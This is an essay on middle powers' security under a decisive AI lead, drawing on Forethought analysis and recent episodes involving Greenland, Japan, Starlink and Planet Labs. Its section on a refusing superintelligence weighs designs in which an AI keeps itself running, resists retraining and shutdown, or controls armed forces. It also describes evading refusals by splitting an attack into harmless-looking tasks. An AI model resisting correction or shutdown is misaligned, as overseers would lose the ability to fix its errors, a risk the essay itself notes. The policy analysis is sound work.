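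A dominant power may also dictate policy to a government that remains independent on paper. In a fictional scenario from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, Donald Trump forces the EU to choose between American and Chinese technology and to drop most of its ethical rules for AI. When some politicians propose special taxes on AI products, he blocks the taxes by threatening to take the United States out of NATO. In the most extreme case, the dominant power conquers a state and annexes its territory or installs a new government.

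These differences change the odds of the Vassal's Wager. In the worked example, the patron has a 38% chance of winning without a catastrophic war or a loss of control. Suppose that, after winning, it has a 95% chance of leaving its ally unconquered but only a 50% chance of letting the ally set its own policy. The chance that the patron wins and the ally escapes conquest is then 36%, and the chance that the ally also sets its own policy is 19%. The wager is therefore much more attractive to a government that mainly fears annexation than to one that wants to control its own taxes and foreign policy.

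### Reasons for restraint

A dominant power might gain very little from conquest. Forethought imagines a United States that produces 99% of the world's output. Seizing the rest would make the country only about 1% richer, and an economy that doubled every year would grow by that much in five days. The United States could therefore let other countries govern themselves and give up almost nothing.

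Occupying a country is also expensive, and a willing partner is usually cheaper and more useful than a country held by force. The United States spent more than $2 trillion on its war in Afghanistan, one of the world's poorest countries, and left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power.

Past leading powers have also accepted limits. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war knows that its lead will shrink, so it has a reason to give up some freedom now in return for rules that will still serve it when it is weaker. Weaker states accept the rules because they limit what the leader can do and give everyone a say. After 1945 the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO, the International Monetary Fund and trade agreements. Ikenberry argues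 that democracies can make such commitments more credibly because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their politicians.

### Reasons for doubt

Ikenberry's argument is much weaker for superintelligence. He argues that victors accept limits on their power because they expect their lead to shrink, but a country whose AI lead kept growing would not have that reason. After 1945 the United States also needed allies against the Soviet Union. It was less careful with countries whose cooperation mattered less, and helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

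The closest precedent for a decisive strategic advantage is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to conquer anyone. That is encouraging, but the advantage was far from decisive, because the United States had few bombs at first and was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a huge army in Europe.

If the rest of the world produced only 1% of global output, the United States would gain little by seizing it, but would also lose little if other countries stopped trading with it in protest. AI could also make occupation easier, because drones and surveillance software could do the work of soldiers, and voters would be less likely to turn against a war in which fewer soldiers died. Courts and legislatures would still restrain a government if officials and soldiers obeyed them, but a leader who could replace those officials and soldiers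 with AI would depend less on their cooperation.

The arguments for expecting restraint therefore apply most strongly to conquest and least to dictating another state's policies. An occupation costs money for as long as it lasts, whereas a threat costs almost nothing if the threatened state gives in. A promise of restraint made during the race would also face the commitment problem, because the winner might have little reason to keep it afterwards.

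### How the superpowers have behaved

#### Greenland

In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European allies with 10% tariffs as part of his campaign to take control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. The threat triggered a market sell-off, and the EU suspended trade talks with the United States. On 21 January Trump ruled out force and then dropped the tariffs (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump finds a ‘solution’ to Greenland crisis*). The Europeans also had reason to settle, because they feared a split in NATO while Ukraine still needed American help (Business Day, 2026).

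The leaders of the three governments signed an agreement on 22 September. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official text, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing space base and set up military areas at two more places. It can propose others, but the parties must agree on the details. Disputes go to a joint committee for 90 days, then to deputy ministers and finally to ministers, but the clause provides no way to break a deadlock between the ministers.

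The agreement has no end date. According to *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (Grieshaber, 2026), if Greenland leaves Denmark, it must stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations. An independent Greenland would therefore not be free to choose its alliances.

The Danish parliament approved the Greenland security agreement with the United States by 109 votes to none in November, and the agreement did not need a vote in the US Senate (CBS News, *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*). Denmark's foreign minister said it removed all uncertainty about the territory, but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding (Bryant, 2026, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*). A week later Trump told reporters, "we got Greenland", and Danish officials replied that he had not (Percival, 2026, *Denmark hits back at Trump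 over "we got Greenland" claim*).

Denmark kept its territory, which is good evidence that a middle power with allies can resist a superpower today. But investors and European trade officials could pressure Washington only because the American economy depends on Europe's. The dispute also casts doubt on the idea that a rich hegemon would not bother with conquest. Denmark had allowed the United States to have bases in Greenland since 1951, but Trump still wanted to own the island. This may be one president's obsession, but a single president with a decisive strategic advantage could do permanent damage.

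#### Japan

China's dispute with Japan began on 7 November 2025, when Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan that threatened Japan's survival could lead to a Japanese military response. China demanded a retraction. In January it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces, and in February it extended the ban to 20 Japanese companies and other bodies. Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium or three rare-earth metals to Japan in June, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*.

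By then the shortages were hurting Japanese companies, The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reported. China also told its citizens not to travel to Japan, and the number of Chinese visitors halved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Biz Community Working to Ease Tokyo-Beijing Tensions*.

Beijing gives a different reason for the export controls. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said they were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from getting nuclear weapons, according to *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That explanation fits a ban on sales to the armed forces better than it fits China's demand that Takaichi retract her remarks.

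She still had not done so a year later, though in January she said that Japan would not automatically fight if China and the United States clashed over Taiwan. Japan has held out with the help of stockpiles and other suppliers. The Financial Times reported that it also asked Washington to help persuade China to relax the controls. If China dominated the world, Japan would have no other superpower to turn to for such help.

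The case is good evidence that China will punish a neighbour for what its leader says about Taiwan. China has not demanded any territory in this dispute, so the case is weak evidence about whether it would try to conquer one.

#### Starlink and Planet Labs

Private companies can also limit what another country's armed forces do. Gupta writes that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, his company SpaceX's satellite internet service, in the area.

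Accounts of this incident differ. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage. He later accepted Musk's version, in which there had been no coverage near Crimea and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. In both versions, a foreign businessman decided whether an attack by Ukraine's armed forces could go ahead. The incident is weak evidence of how the American government would behave with such power, because Musk made the decision.

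The White House asked Planet Labs to withhold its images of the war with Iran. Gupta, citing Bloomberg, says the company would still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. The White House may simply have wanted to protect American forces, as most governments at war would. But neither its request nor the company's decision to withhold the images needed a new law or a court order, and foreign users had no say in either. The suspension of Fable 5 was similar in that respect.

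Customers can reduce this kind of control by using other suppliers. European companies also sell satellite images, for example. But if one country's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, there would be no comparable replacement.

### A superintelligence that refuses

The winner may have no reason to keep its promises, so Forethought wants to build restraint into the AI. This second stage of its plan is a backup in case access and bargaining do not keep middle powers strong enough.

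If the United States seemed headed for total dominance, middle powers would first demand a pause. Forethought thinks the United States might refuse, especially if it believed the AI was safe, and notes that a pause would only postpone the problem. Middle powers would therefore also demand a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone overpower them. With such an AI, the United States could still grow much richer than everyone else, but it could not use the AI to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

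#### What would make it binding

Training one model to refuse would not be enough, because the American government could get around it. The left-hand column lists the ways of doing so that Forethought mentions, and the right-hand column lists what might be needed to block each one.

| Way round the refusal | What would have to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Retrain the AI | Nobody can change the model without the consent of the AI or of foreign inspectors |
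| Train a more powerful AI that obeys | Inspectors or the existing AI can detect and stop every large training run, including secret ones |
| Switch the AI off | The AI can keep itself running |
| Pass a law that requires it to obey | The AI refuses whatever the law requires |
| Destroy its data centres | The AI controls the armed forces or has copies that they cannot reach |

Inspectors would therefore have to examine much more than the model. Even if it refused 10,000 test orders to attack Canada, they might not know whether a general with loyal troops and an obedient AI could overpower the model. Forethought compares judging this to predicting who would win a civil war. If inspectors were 95% sure that each of the five routes was closed, and the routes were independent, they could be only 77% sure that all five were closed.

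The instruction would be hard to write. An AI that refused to help with invasions but nothing else would leave a government free to dictate other states' policy through trade threats, while a ban on helping with any kind of pressure would also cover ordinary tariffs and sanctions. The United States would insist on an exception for self-defence, but Trump also described his campaign for Greenland as a matter of national security, according to *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark—and What It Means for Greenland's Sovereignty* (Sutherland, 2026). A government could also evade the instruction by dividing an attack into harmless-looking tasks, such as mapping a power grid or designing a drone, and giving each to a different copy of the AI.

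#### Why the United States might refuse

Forethought's hopeful argument is that Washington would give up very little by respecting other countries' sovereignty. It could still become rich and protect itself, and conquering other countries is not an important aim of American policy. In return, those countries would cooperate economically, leave its data centres alone and stop threatening nuclear war.

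But a truly binding arrangement would require the United States to hand military and political power to an AI permanently. Forethought admits that Americans might think this insane. That reaction would be reasonable, because an AI that its operators cannot retrain or switch off is very close to what people mean by loss of control. If its training had gone slightly wrong, nobody could correct the mistake. Middle powers would be accepting a greater risk of losing control of superintelligence in exchange for a lower risk of American domination.

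Forethought thinks the realistic path is for the United States to give such an AI control gradually, with no clear moment after which people could no longer take it back. This might be easier for American politicians to accept, but allies would not know when the promise had become binding. They would also lose bargaining power while they waited, so Forethought advises them to start pressing for such limits now.

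A fully binding refusal is a poor basis for a middle power's security, because it is unlikely and dangerous. A refusal that the American government could remove, but only with difficulty, is more promising. If removing it took six months and foreign inspectors checked the model every month, allies would have about five months' warning. The warning would be useful only while they could still respond.

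### Weaker safeguards

Forethought suggests that allies start by asking to see the rules that developers write for powerful AI systems used in the American government, including what those systems must refuse to do. This requires few resources, and a change in the rules could serve as an early warning.

But the rules for public models may not apply to military ones, which matter most here. Gupta cites reports that Anthropic's guidelines for classified military work will differ from those for its public models. A company can also lose a contract over its principles. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic over its limits on military use, OpenAI took its place within hours.

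Governments could also require military AI to obey international law, which forbids states from annexing each other's territory by force. Many armies already teach soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders. If AI replaced those soldiers and obeyed every order, other countries would lose that protection. But the hegemon's own lawyers would probably decide what the law required in disputed cases. International law also permits a great deal of economic pressure, so this safeguard would do little to stop the hegemon from dictating other countries' policies.

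Competition between suppliers is more useful against economic dependence, since it keeps prices down and means a country doesn't have to rely on one businessman's decisions. It protects much less against governments, because nearly all the leading companies are American or Chinese. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security services on demand, and the US government can put heavy pressure on American companies. Competition also made it easier for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic. If one superpower won the AI race decisively, its companies might be the only ones worth buying from.

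Middle powers should ask for all three safeguards, which require little and would deal with different forms of domination. None of them would stop a government that had a decisive lead and was determined to use it.

### Would it matter who won?

Some governments think an American victory would be much safer than a Chinese one. The United States has elections, a free press and courts that sometimes rule against the government. Anthropic, for example, won a temporary order against the administration in one court, although another refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Allies can also lobby Congress and wait for another president. In China, one party controls the government and the courts, and foreigners can see little of how its leaders make decisions. A fictional scenario from Clingendael illustrates the fear of a Chinese victory, though it isn't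 evidence of what would happen. In it, countries aligned with China are worse off than those aligned with the United States, and Beijing uses software updates to take control of Russia's automated industries, where robots stop responding to Russian commands.

Others think the difference would be small, because overwhelming power would change whichever country won. An American president who no longer needed allies, soldiers or a broad tax base would face weaker checks than presidents face today. Forethought notes that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the United States, and that if America dominated the world, the failure of its political system would harm everyone. China has not fought a major war since 1979 and says it will never seek hegemony. This is only somewhat reassuring, because China has never had the power to dominate the world.

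The answer also depends on where a country is. Taiwan, which China claims, has the most to fear from a Chinese victory. Japan and India have territorial disputes with China but no comparable ones with the United States. Australia and South Korea have no dispute with China over inhabited land, but both are American allies that China has punished economically. For all five, an American victory looks safer, though still risky.

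Denmark and Canada, by contrast, have recently faced threats to their territory from Washington, since Trump has also repeatedly called for Canada to become the 51st American state. But both are democracies with close ties to American society, which may protect them better than distance from Beijing would. An American victory might leave them richer than a Chinese one would, but under heavier pressure. Neither superpower is an obvious threat to the territory of Brazil or South Africa. The Hindustan Times column points out that many countries in the global south have always seen America as a bully, so they may see little reason to prefer its victory.

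The race may also have no single winner. According to the same column, diplomats have heard American and Chinese officials proudly call their countries a "G2", and Trump has delayed promised arms sales to Taiwan. If the two superpowers divided the world into spheres of influence, Japan could end up in China's and Canada in America's, each under the power that has recently put the most pressure on it.
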